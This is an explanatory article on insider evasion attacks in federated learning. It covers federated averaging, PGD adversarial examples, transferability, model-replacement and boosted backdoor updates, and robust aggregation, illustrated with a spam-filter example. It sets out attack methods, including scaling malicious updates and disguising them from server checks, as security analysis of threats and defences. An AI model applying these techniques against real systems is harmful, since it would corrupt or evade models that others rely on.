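# Insider threats in federated learning: clients that train honestly and attack after deployment

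## Federated training, adversarial examples and the client that waits

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners. A phone, a hospital or a bank trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back the changed model without sharing the records. This avoids pooling private data, but it also lets strangers take part in training. Most security research on federated learning concerns participants who corrupt the training. An insider can also follow every rule during training, wait until the finished model is in use, and then use its own share of the training data to build inputs that the model gets wrong.

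Suppose three mail providers, A, B and C, jointly train a spam filter because they want a better one than any of them could train alone. None of them may show its customers' mail to the others. Provider C, or someone who controls it, wants certain messages to get past the filter at A and B. *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduces the problem with a very similar example.

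### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), a paper from a group at Google, introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, divides each round of training into five steps. First, a central server picks some of the participants, called clients. Those clients download the current weights (the numbers that fix the model's behaviour) and a training program. Each client runs the program on its own data, adjusting the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The server then collects the results, and finally combines them into a new shared model, called the global model. The next round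 starts from that model.

For the last step the server takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ are the weights that client $k$ reached by training on its own data in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of examples it holds, and $n$ is the total number held by the clients in that round.

Suppose A has 60,000 labelled messages, B has 30,000 and C has 10,000, and the weight that makes the word "invoice" count towards spam starts the round at 0.50. Local training takes it to 0.40 at A, where many customers run businesses and receive real invoices, to 0.80 at B and to 1.00 at C. The server computes 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.58. Provider C trained as instructed, and doubling the weight on its own copy moved the shared one by only 0.05.

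McMahan and colleagues got a bad result when they averaged the weights of two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. But when the two networks started from the same weights and then trained on different data, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server starts every round by sending out one common model. The method also reduces communication, because a client can make several passes over its data before it reports back. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a scheme in which clients report after every gradient step.

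The clients' data usually differ, and such data are called heterogeneous or non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Avent and colleagues distinguish several kinds of difference, all of which could arise among the mail providers. One provider may receive far more spam than another. Their customers may write in different languages. Spam may look different from place to place, with fake parcel notices at A and fake job offers at C. Customers may also disagree about labels, so that one provider's customers mark as spam what another's consider a newsletter. A also has six times as much mail as C. Real federations probably mix all of these differences, but most experiments imitate only the first, by dividing the classes of one public dataset unevenly among the clients.

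Federations also differ in size. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other personal devices. Avent and colleagues put a typical population between a million and ten billion, from which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round, so any one phone will probably help train a model at most once. The cross-silo setting joins organisations such as banks and hospitals. In *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Huang, Huang and Liu (2022) put the usual number of clients within a hundred, and most of them take part in every round. The mail providers are a small cross-silo federation. The difference in size matters a lot for an insider, since one phone holds a tiny fraction of the training data and C holds a tenth.

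### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. An attack that feeds such inputs to a finished model, and leaves its weights alone, is an evasion attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task down as training turned around. Training holds the data fixed and searches for weights that make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss large:

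$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is its correct label, $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, and $\delta$ is the change to the input. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because anyone could change the classifier's output by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck.

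The notation $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ denotes the largest change to any single number in the input. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255, the most common in this literature, therefore lets each colour value move by at most 8 of its 255 steps, a change that is hard to see. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0, because a second constraint keeps every value within the valid range.

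Other experiments measure the budget as the Euclidean length of the whole change, so their figures are not directly comparable with a limit on each value. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74. Kim and colleagues allow a length of 4.5, which is a much larger change on the same 0-to-1 scale.

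The usual way to find the change is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value one small step in the harmful direction. If a value has now strayed outside the budget, the attacker puts it back at the edge (this is the "projection"). Then the attacker computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats. In symbols:

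$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a red value that starts at 120 and always moves upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of full size and stops.

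Ten steps are common, and some evidence suggests that they are enough. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few steps. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that an attacker who relies on gradients will seldom do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two small image datasets.

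Mail is harder to alter than images, because an attacker can't change a word by 8/255 and the altered message must still sell the spammer's product. A budget for the mail example might be five changed words. C could drop "invoice", which it knows has a high weight, and add a few words common in honest mail. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about malware, which an attacker has to disguise without breaking it. The paper includes such limits in the set of allowed changes, so the optimisation problem keeps its form. But the evidence on insiders comes overwhelmingly from images, and the spam filter is more an illustration than a tested case.

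### Why an example made on one model fools another

PGD uses the model's gradient, and computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the weights of the model under attack (the target model), black-box if the attacker has none of them, and grey-box if the attacker knows part of the target or has a closely related model. An attacker without the target's weights can train or obtain another model for the same task, called a surrogate model, and run PGD on it in the hope that the resulting examples also fool the target. Examples that do are said to transfer.

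Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large fraction of their adversarial examples also fooled networks they had trained from scratch on data that shared no examples with the original training set. Transfer therefore does not require an insider, and the question for federated learning is how much an insider's position adds.

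One explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models concerns decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of inputs where a model switches from one answer to another. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how far they had to move correctly classified inputs in various directions before each model changed its answer. The boundaries of two models were usually closer to each other than to the input. In one comparison of two neural networks on handwritten digits, the first network's boundary was an average distance of 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary differed from it by 0.32. The attack could move an input by up to 5, far enough past the first boundary that it would usually cross the second as well.

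One objection to this account is that similarity is symmetrical, yet examples sometimes transfer well from one model to another and badly in the opposite direction. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reviews this objection and responds by explaining transfer without appealing to overall similarity. A particular altered input transfers if the original and the altered version lie on opposite sides of some boundary of the target, however the two models behave elsewhere. This is true, but it comes close to restating what transfer is, and it gives an attacker little help in choosing a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues themselves built a variant of the digits task on which examples failed to transfer between two simple kinds of model, so transfer is common but not guaranteed.

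Demontis and colleagues look at gradients instead. The attacker changes the input in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. If the target's gradient at that input points in roughly the same direction, the change raises the target's loss too. If the two gradients are at right angles, a small change has almost no effect on the target's loss. This alignment is one of three factors in their analysis. The others are the size of the target's gradients and the smoothness of the surrogate's loss. A target with large gradients is easy to fool whichever surrogate the attacker uses, because small changes to the input can change its loss sharply. Simpler surrogates tend to have smoother losses and often work better, because the attack does not get stuck on quirks that only the surrogate has.

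Neither account explains why separately trained models should agree. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces the agreement to the data. Datasets contain patterns, which the paper calls non-robust features, that predict the label but that people do not notice and a tiny change to the input can reverse. A model trained only for accuracy will use these patterns like any others, and two models trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones.

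Ilyas and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 pictures slightly so that a standard network assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then relabelled the pictures with those classes. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as ships, for example. A new network trained on this set still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for chance and 95.3% for normal training. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes. The group also trained five network designs on a similar mislabelled set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way, and they cite a way to construct examples that do not. But if shared data lead to shared non-robust features, a client that holds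 part of the target's training data has an advantage over an outsider.

A recent study supports this, though the size of the effect varied widely with the attack method. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of faked images, varying the network design, the pretraining data and the final training data. They then tested adversarial examples made against each detector on all the others, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the other characteristics matched, sharing the final training data raised the share of fakes that went undetected by 3 percentage points under one attack method and by 19 under another. Sharing the exact network design raised it by 22 and 13 points respectively.

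These detectors were trained centrally, and "sharing data" meant training on the same kinds of fake, whereas an insider in a federation has only part of the training data. The figures suggest that an insider's data help it attack, but how much they help depends heavily on the attack. They also suggest that knowing the network's design, which a client may well learn from the training program it receives, can matter as much as the data.

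### The insider's threat model

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2023) states the insider's most plainly. The attacker wants the deployed model to misclassify inputs, and any wrong answer counts as success. It knows the task and has the data of the clients it controls, but it doesn't have the target's weights or anyone else's data. It can alter the inputs it submits, within the budget. Unlike attackers who poison the model or plant a backdoor in it, it does not tamper with training.

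The attacker controls $M$ of the $N$ clients and waits until the model is deployed to attack. During training, those $M$ clients follow the server's instructions whenever they are selected and send honest updates computed from real data. Outside the federation, the attacker pools their data and trains a surrogate on it in the ordinary way. The attacker then runs PGD, or a similar method, on the surrogate and submits the altered inputs to the deployed model. The formula for adversarial examples is unchanged except that the surrogate's weights, $\theta'$, replace the target's. The server cannot detect the attacker before the altered inputs are submitted, because until then it sees only what it would see from honest clients.

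Li and colleagues assume that a participant lacks the model it helped to train. They defend the assumption with the example of Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word by federated learning. The user installs an app, which does the training and exchanges encrypted data with the server. To get the weights, an attacker would have to break into the app or intercept and decrypt its traffic, which Li and colleagues consider far more laborious than keeping one's own data. Avent and colleagues instead treat access to the weights as the normal case, because the server broadcasts the model to the clients at the start of each round. They consider the black-box attacker generally a poor description of federated learning. They also add an intermediate case, the "stale" white box, in which a client has kept the weights from some earlier round.

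The disagreement is about engineering, and the answer can differ between federations. A phone owner uses a sealed app, but a mail provider that runs the training software on its own servers and then filters its customers' mail with the result probably has a copy of the filter on disk. It therefore makes sense to distinguish insiders who have only data from those who also hold a model.

Kim and colleagues study the second. How much a copy of the model helps an attacker depends on how the federation trains. Under plain federated averaging, all clients get the same weights, so provider C can run PGD on its own filter and know that the filters at A and B will respond identically. It needs no surrogate and doesn't have to rely on transfer. In personalised federated learning, each client's model is adapted to its own data. C's filter is then similar to A's but not identical, so C can only hope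 that its examples transfer, though it has a much better surrogate than an outsider could build.

| Attacker | What it holds | Where it builds its examples | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | No part of the federation's data or model | A surrogate trained separately | Black-box |
| Insider with data only | Its clients' share of the training data | A surrogate trained on that share | Black-box |
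| Insider with a model, one model for all | Its data and the global model | The global model itself | White-box |
| Insider with a model, personalised training | Its data and its own version of the model | Its own version | Grey-box |

Papers don't always use the table's labels in the same way. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, describe an attacker that knows the task, its own data and its own local model, in a federation where the clients' models differ. They call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, but Kim and colleagues call nearly the same position grey-box. Anyone comparing results across papers therefore has to check what information each attacker has.

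Xiong and colleagues' attacker may be a current or former client, and a single client is enough to mount the attack. A provider that trained honestly for a year and then left the federation would still have its mail archive, and perhaps an old copy of the filter.

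## How the insider differs from poisoning and backdoor attackers

Provider C could also attack the spam filter while helping to train it. It could relabel the spam in its archive as legitimate mail before each round, which is data poisoning, or send the server weights that training on its mail would not produce, which is model poisoning. Both attacks corrupt the filter, whereas an insider helps train it honestly and alters the messages it sends after deployment.

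Poisoners have different goals. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) calls an attack untargeted if it aims to lower the model's accuracy on inputs in general. A company might do this to make a competitor's service slightly worse. A loss of a few percentage points is hard to notice because the operator doesn't know what accuracy the model would otherwise have reached. A backdoor attacker wants errors only on inputs with a property it has chosen. The property may occur naturally, like a racing stripe on a car (a semantic backdoor), or be an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern the attacker adds to a picture.

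Shejwalkar and colleagues also distinguish attacks that disrupt the service for everyone by causing errors on ordinary inputs from attacks that use a crafted input to evade the model. The insider has the same aim under this distinction as a backdoor attacker who uses an artificial trigger, since both submit altered inputs. But the backdoor attacker has trained the model to respond to the alteration, while the insider exploits weaknesses that remain after honest training.

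| | Insider | Untargeted poisoner | Backdoor attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it breaks the rules | Only after deployment | During training | During training, sometimes in a single round |
| What it changes | The input | The model | The model, and also the input if the trigger is artificial |
| Traces during training | None | Unusual updates, lower accuracy | Unusual updates, with accuracy mostly intact |
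| What it needs at attack time | A surrogate or a copy of the model, and control over each input | Nothing | An input with the trigger, or nothing if the trigger occurs naturally |
| Where a defence could act | On submitted inputs, or by making the model resist altered inputs | On updates and on the model's accuracy | On updates, or on the finished model |

Li and colleagues note that an insider could also send trial queries to the deployed model, if the system allows it. An insider could poison the training as well, but would then lose the protection of having sent only honest updates.

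### Model replacement and boosted updates

A client that wants to corrupt the shared model has to overcome the averaging. In the earlier example, provider C doubled the weight on "invoice" in its own copy and moved the shared weight by only 0.05. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, get round this with a method they call model replacement. The attacker trains a backdoored model $X$, works out how it differs from the current global model $G$, and multiplies the difference before sending it:

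$$\tilde{L} = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(X - G) + G$$

$n$ is the number of participants, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which controls how far each round moves the global model. The server's averaging divides every client's change by $n/\eta$, so the multiplication undoes this and brings the new global model close to $X$. The match is not exact because the honest clients' changes also count, but these increasingly cancel out as training converges.

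Provider C holds a tenth of the mail, so its factor is 10. Suppose it wants to lower the shared weight on "invoice" from 0.50 to 0.10. It multiplies the change it wants, −0.40, by 10 and sends a change of −4.0, or a weight of −3.5. If A and B send their honest 0.40 and 0.80, the server computes 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × (−3.5) = 0.13. This is close to C's target, but C had to send a number far outside the range of the others.

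Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, of whom the server picked 10 at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were painted green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a striped wall. One malicious update in one round, scaled up 100 times, raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other pictures. The effect faded gradually as honest clients went on training. An attacker that only mislabelled its training data, without scaling its update, failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. When attackers could take part repeatedly, model replacement by 1% of the participants worked as well as data poisoning by 20%.

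Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, use a similar multiplication, which they call boosting. In their main experiment, all ten clients trained in every round on small greyscale pictures of clothing. One malicious client tried to make the global model classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. It trained towards the wrong label and multiplied the resulting change by ten, the number of clients. After three rounds the global model was highly confident in the wrong answer, and it still learned to classify the other pictures well. Without boosting, even 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal in the attacker's data had no effect.

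A server could detect such updates. When Bhagoji and colleagues added the malicious update alone to the global model, the resulting accuracy never came within 10% of the global model's. The update's distances from the honest updates also exposed it. But the attacker can train against both checks. In a refined version of the attack, it alternated between training toward the wrong label and making its update resemble an honest one, guided by its own correctly labelled data and the average of the other clients' updates from the previous round. The malicious update's accuracy then stayed close to the global model's, and its distances from honest updates overlapped with those between honest clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues similarly add a penalty for whatever the server's detector measures.

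Poisoning and backdoor attackers have to send updates that honest training would not produce, though a detector may miss them. To avoid detection, they also have to know or guess what the server checks. The insider trains honestly and attacks after deployment, so it doesn't need to send false updates or disguise them.

### What robust aggregation can and cannot detect

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that discards or limits suspicious updates. Krum sums the distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of updates and $f$ is the assumed number of attackers. It keeps only the update with the smallest sum. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates with small sums. Trimmed mean treats each weight separately, dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the rest. Norm bounding checks only the length of an update.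 If an update $\nabla$ is longer than a threshold $\tau$, the server multiplies it by $\tau / \|\nabla\|$, which shortens it to the threshold without changing its direction.

Krum needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker, so suppose two more mail providers, D and E, have joined and every provider now counts equally. The shared weight for "invoice" started the round at 0.50, and A, B, D and E send weights of 0.40, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.75. The table shows the shared weight after the round if C sends its malicious −3.50 and if C sends its honest 1.00.

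| Rule | C sends −3.50 | C sends 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.17 | 0.73 |
| Krum | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Norm bounding, with changes limited to 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

All three rules limit the damage from the malicious value. When C is honest, norm bounding leaves its value unchanged, and trimmed mean drops it along with the honest value from A, whose business customers receive real invoices. But dropping C's value doesn't stop an insider, because C still has its mail archive and can train a surrogate on it.

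Li and colleagues point out that selection rules such as Krum cannot remove clients that show no hostile behaviour during training. Two clients that hold the same data and run the same program send the same update, even if one of them will attack after deployment, so any rule that rejects one must reject the other. An aggregation rule can't identify the insider, but it may still affect the insider's chances of success by changing the trained model.

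These rules are unreliable even against poisoners. Krum adopts one client's update whole, so the attacker no longer has to overcome the average. Bhagoji and colleagues boosted their disguised update by a factor of 2 instead of 10, and Krum selected it in 26 of 40 rounds. They also attacked a rule that takes the median value of each weight, this time without boosting, and the global model gave the wrong answer with a confidence of about 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds.

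If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method for protecting clients' privacy, the server sees only the combined update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this makes their attack easier, because the server can neither spot a malicious update nor trace it to a client. Secure aggregation makes no difference to an insider, who sends only honest updates during training.

### What the insider gives up

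The insider goes unnoticed but gives up control over how the model behaves. Bagdasaryan and colleagues illustrate this loss with an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain advertisement for a stop sign. With adversarial examples, the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards. A semantic backdoor would make every car with the model misread the advertisement without further work by the attacker. Similarly, a backdoor in the spam filter could let through all messages that mention a particular shop, whoever sends them. The insider has to rework each message and can only do so for messages it sends or controls.

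Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider artificial pixel triggers strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because a trigger requires the attacker to corrupt the training and alter the input, while an adversarial example requires only altering the input. This is convincing if the attacker can compute a reliable adversarial example. An insider without a copy of the model depends on transfer, which may fail, and has to compute a new example for each input. A planted trigger stays the same for every input, so an attacker who can get one into the model may well prefer it.

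### How strong poisoning is under realistic conditions

Early poisoning experiments often gave the attacker control of 20% or more of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that real attackers would control far fewer, and they tested such attackers in simulated cross-device federations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with the server picking 25 to 50 clients per round. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% when 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, and to 82.9% when 0.01% poisoned the model. On a dataset of shopping records, the same data poisoning barely changed accuracy, but model poisoning lowered it from 85.4% to 76.4%. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

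The main reason is that the server picks only a small fraction of clients each round, so most rounds include no attacker. Another reason is that Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. Under plain averaging, a model poisoner can multiply its update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and one such update ruins the model. The 82.9% is therefore the accuracy of the best version of the model, and an operator that deployed the last version could get much lower accuracy.

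For cross-silo federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues found data poisoning completely ineffective. They consider model poisoning unlikely there, because an outsider would need lasting control of a bank's or hospital's systems, and a member that did it would be breaking a contract. They contrast such control with data breaches, which are usually brief and only let the thief copy information. Copied information is enough for an insider's attack, so a thief who stole C's mail archive in one night would have the same material as an insider with only data.

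The largest comparison of poisoning attacks and defences so far gives the attackers much better conditions. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using two training algorithms and dividing classes either evenly or unevenly among the clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. All clients took part in every round. In a test that varied the number of attackers, 5, 10 or 24 of the 50 clients were attackers.

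Crude attacks did very well under these conditions. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences, was 71.2% without an attack, 50.3% when attackers sent random noise, and 50.5% under a much more elaborate attack built to get past Krum. Among the backdoors, a simple pixel trigger planted through mislabelled pictures succeeded 74.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.3% for model replacement. The alternating attack by Bhagoji and colleagues succeeded only 5.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 43.0% on the digits. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to settings the attacker must tune for each dataset and training algorithm. The disguise that worked well in the original experiment may therefore be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

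The defences varied just as much in effectiveness. Averaged over the data-poisoning and backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, the attackers succeeded 57.9% of the time under plain averaging and 8.6% under Multi-Krum. Trimmed mean did not help (62.2%), and limiting the length of updates helped very little (54.5%). Most defences also did worse when classes were unevenly divided among clients, as they usually are in practice. Zhang and colleagues found almost no defence robust in that case.

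*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), a measurement study, falls between these two in the number of attackers. It simulated 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, with uneven data, devices of different speeds and connections that sometimes failed. The server picked 10 clients at random each round and used plain averaging with no defence. The study tested six backdoor attacks on six datasets of images, text and tables, and measured success over the last tenth of the training rounds so that one unusually successful final round could not decide the result.

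In the idealised experiment, with evenly divided data and reliable devices, several attacks succeeded almost completely on many datasets. In the realistic one, the results depended heavily on the dataset. On hospital records, an attack that uses rare, unusual inputs still worked, while model replacement and two others stayed weak however many clients were malicious. On shopping records, one attack reached a high success rate at only one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that proportion too, which any operator would notice. On CIFAR-10 and two text datasets, several attacks still worked well.

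Chen and colleagues did not let attackers scale up their updates, because scaling lowers ordinary accuracy and so exposes the attacker. The restriction is reasonable for a careful attacker, but model replacement depends on scaling, so the restriction partly explains its poor results. Their point about random selection is stronger. Some earlier studies assumed that a fixed number of attackers take part in every round. If 10 of 100 clients are selected at random, an attacker would need to control roughly 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance that at least 4 of those selected are malicious.

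Poisoning is a serious threat when attackers are numerous or regularly selected, but a much smaller one when they are few and the server picks clients at random. Random selection gives little protection against an insider, which does not need to be in any particular round and keeps its data whether or not the server picks it. But these results can't show which attacker is more dangerous, because untargeted poisoning lowers accuracy on everyone's inputs, while an insider's success rate counts only the inputs it has altered.

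### Clients that want other clients' data

Some clients follow the protocol and use the models they receive to learn about other clients' data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to do this. A client can try to find out whether a particular record was in the training data, or whether the data have some general property. It can also train a second network to generate inputs that resemble other clients' data, using the global model to judge how realistic they are. In the mail federation, a curious provider might try to find out whether a particular message passed through a competitor's servers.

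A client that tries to learn other clients' private data can be as hard to detect during training as an insider, but the insider's aim is to cause errors. One client could do both. If it reconstructed some of the others' data, it could presumably train a better surrogate model.

Yue and colleagues describe a different client, which they call "maliciously curious". It manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' training data. The attack builds on gradient inversion. The attacker starts with random noise, calculates the gradient the noise would produce as training data, and adjusts the noise until its gradient matches one that a real client produced. Researchers usually assume that the server does this, because it receives each client's gradient. Yue and colleagues show that a client can do it too, and that manipulating its updates helps.

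Unlike the insider, this client breaks the rules during training and looks like a poisoner to the server. The usual defences can still fail against it, because rules designed to protect a model's accuracy do not necessarily protect the clients' data. Yue and colleagues found that some combinations of robust aggregation and privacy protection made the leak worse, and that a badly chosen defence improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% over the baseline.

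### Where surveys place evasion by participants

Recent surveys give insiders little or no coverage. For *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) screened 2,002 papers and kept 217, which they divide between security and privacy. Their summary of the security threats lists poisoning, Byzantine attacks (clients send arbitrary or harmful updates) and Sybil attacks (one attacker poses as many clients). The introduction also mentions "adversarial manipulations", but the example search terms cover data poisoning and backdoors and omit evasion and adversarial examples. A paper on insiders could still have matched the general term "federated learning attacks".

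Zhang and colleagues sort attacks into model poisoning, data poisoning and combinations of the two. In 2026, Chen and colleagues divided the attacks they studied into untargeted poisoning and backdoors, and left attacks on privacy to future work. Neither scheme has a category for a client that trains honestly and attacks later, though this is not a flaw in their experiments, since both set out to study poisoning. The older survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats evasion as a separate threat. Li and colleagues observe that most research on adversarial examples in federated learning has assumed an attacker with full access to the model, and that transfer attacks have received little attention. An operator that took its list of threats from the recent surveys could check every update and never test the finished model on altered inputs.

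## Simulations in which the insider has only its training data

Nearly all the experimental evidence on an insider that has its own data but no copy of the model comes from Li and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint and a revised 2024 journal version. They split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random among 100 simulated clients, so each client held 500 images, about 50 from each of the ten classes. For mail, this would be like having a hundred small providers whose customers all receive much the same kind of mail.

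The clients trained either ResNet50, a 50-layer network commonly used to recognise images, or a much smaller convolutional neural network (CNN) that McMahan and colleagues had used in their first experiments on federated averaging. In each round, a client made five passes over its pictures with ResNet50 or one pass with the CNN.

Li and colleagues stopped training once the global model correctly classified 90% of unaltered pictures with ResNet50, or 75% with the CNN, because they also wanted to compare federated models with centrally trained ones of equal accuracy. With further training, the federated models reached 92.3% and 76.8%, so the attacked models were slightly less accurate than the ones an operator would probably deploy.

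For each attack, some clients were chosen at random as the insiders, and the surrogate was trained on one machine using their pooled images. The attacks used PGD with ten steps, a budget of 8/255 and no random restarts.

### Transfer rate and transfer accuracy

Li and colleagues measure success in two ways, both built from four sets of pictures. Let $x$ be all the test pictures, $f'$ the surrogate and $f$ the target:

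- $s_1$: pictures that $f'$ classifies correctly before any change
- $s_2$: pictures whose altered version $f'$ misclassifies
- $s_3$: pictures that $f$ classifies correctly before any change
- $s_4$: pictures whose altered version $f$ misclassifies

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3 \cap s_4|}{|s_1 \cap s_2 \cap s_3|} \qquad\qquad \text{transfer accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|s_4|}{|x|}$$

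The transfer rate is the share of altered pictures that fool the target, counted only among those that fool the surrogate and that both models classified correctly before the alteration. Transfer accuracy is the share of all pictures that the target still classifies correctly after the attack. An attacker wants a high transfer rate and a low transfer accuracy.

A weak surrogate can look very different under the two measures. The table below uses invented numbers for 1,000 pictures. The target classifies 900 of them correctly before the attack and misclassifies the other 100 both before and after it. One surrogate is as accurate as the target, while the other was trained on too little data and classifies only 300 pictures correctly.

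| Invented example, 1,000 pictures | Strong surrogate | Weak surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate correct at first | 900 | 300 |
| Of those, altered version fools the surrogate | 900 | 300 |
| Of those, target correct at first | 840 | 290 |
| Of those, altered version fools the target | 420 | 145 |
| **Transfer rate** | **50%** | **50%** |
| Other altered pictures that the target gets wrong | 120 | 155 |
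| All altered pictures that the target gets wrong | 540 | 300 |
| **Transfer accuracy** | **46%** | **70%** |

Both surrogates have a transfer rate of 50%, but the strong one causes 440 new errors and the weak one only 200, because the weak surrogate's transfer rate covers fewer than a third of the pictures. This may not matter to an attacker that can choose its inputs, since it can check each picture on its own surrogate and submit only those that the surrogate first got right and then got wrong. For an attacker that has to get one particular message through, a weak surrogate's transfer rate overstates the chance of success.

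Transfer accuracy has the opposite fault of including errors that the attack did not cause. When Li and colleagues trained surrogates centrally on all 50,000 pictures, transfer accuracy was 24.3% for ResNet50 and 30.6% for the CNN. But the CNN had misclassified a quarter of the pictures before the attack, so its accuracy fell by about 45 percentage points, compared with about 66 for ResNet50. The transfer rates, 71.9% for ResNet50 and 56.6% for the CNN, show this difference better. Most of the results that follow are transfer rates.

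### How success depends on the amount of data

With plain PGD and a centrally trained ResNet50 surrogate, the results were as follows.

| Clients the attacker controls | Pictures it holds | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 57.7% |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 90% |
| 30 | 15,000 | 83.9% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 68.9% |

A single client had almost no success. Fifty pictures per class are far too few to train a network like ResNet50 from scratch, so the surrogate learns little about the classes and doesn't resemble the target much. With ten clients the attack worked more often than not, and with 20 it nearly always worked. It worked less often against the CNN, where the transfer rate at 20 clients was about 50%, close to the 56.6% that an attacker with all the data achieved.

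The attack in the last row appears to be the same one that gave the 71.9% above, and Li and colleagues do not explain why the results differ. The difference may reflect variation between training runs, in which case differences of a few points elsewhere in these results mean little.

An attacker with a fifth of the data did better against ResNet50 than one with all of it. Li and colleagues suggest that two opposing effects explain this. A surrogate trained on little data is inaccurate, so its decision boundaries lie far from the target's, and more data brings them closer. Once the surrogate is about as accurate as the target, more data no longer helps in this way, but the two models still differ because the surrogate was trained in one place and the target by averaging.

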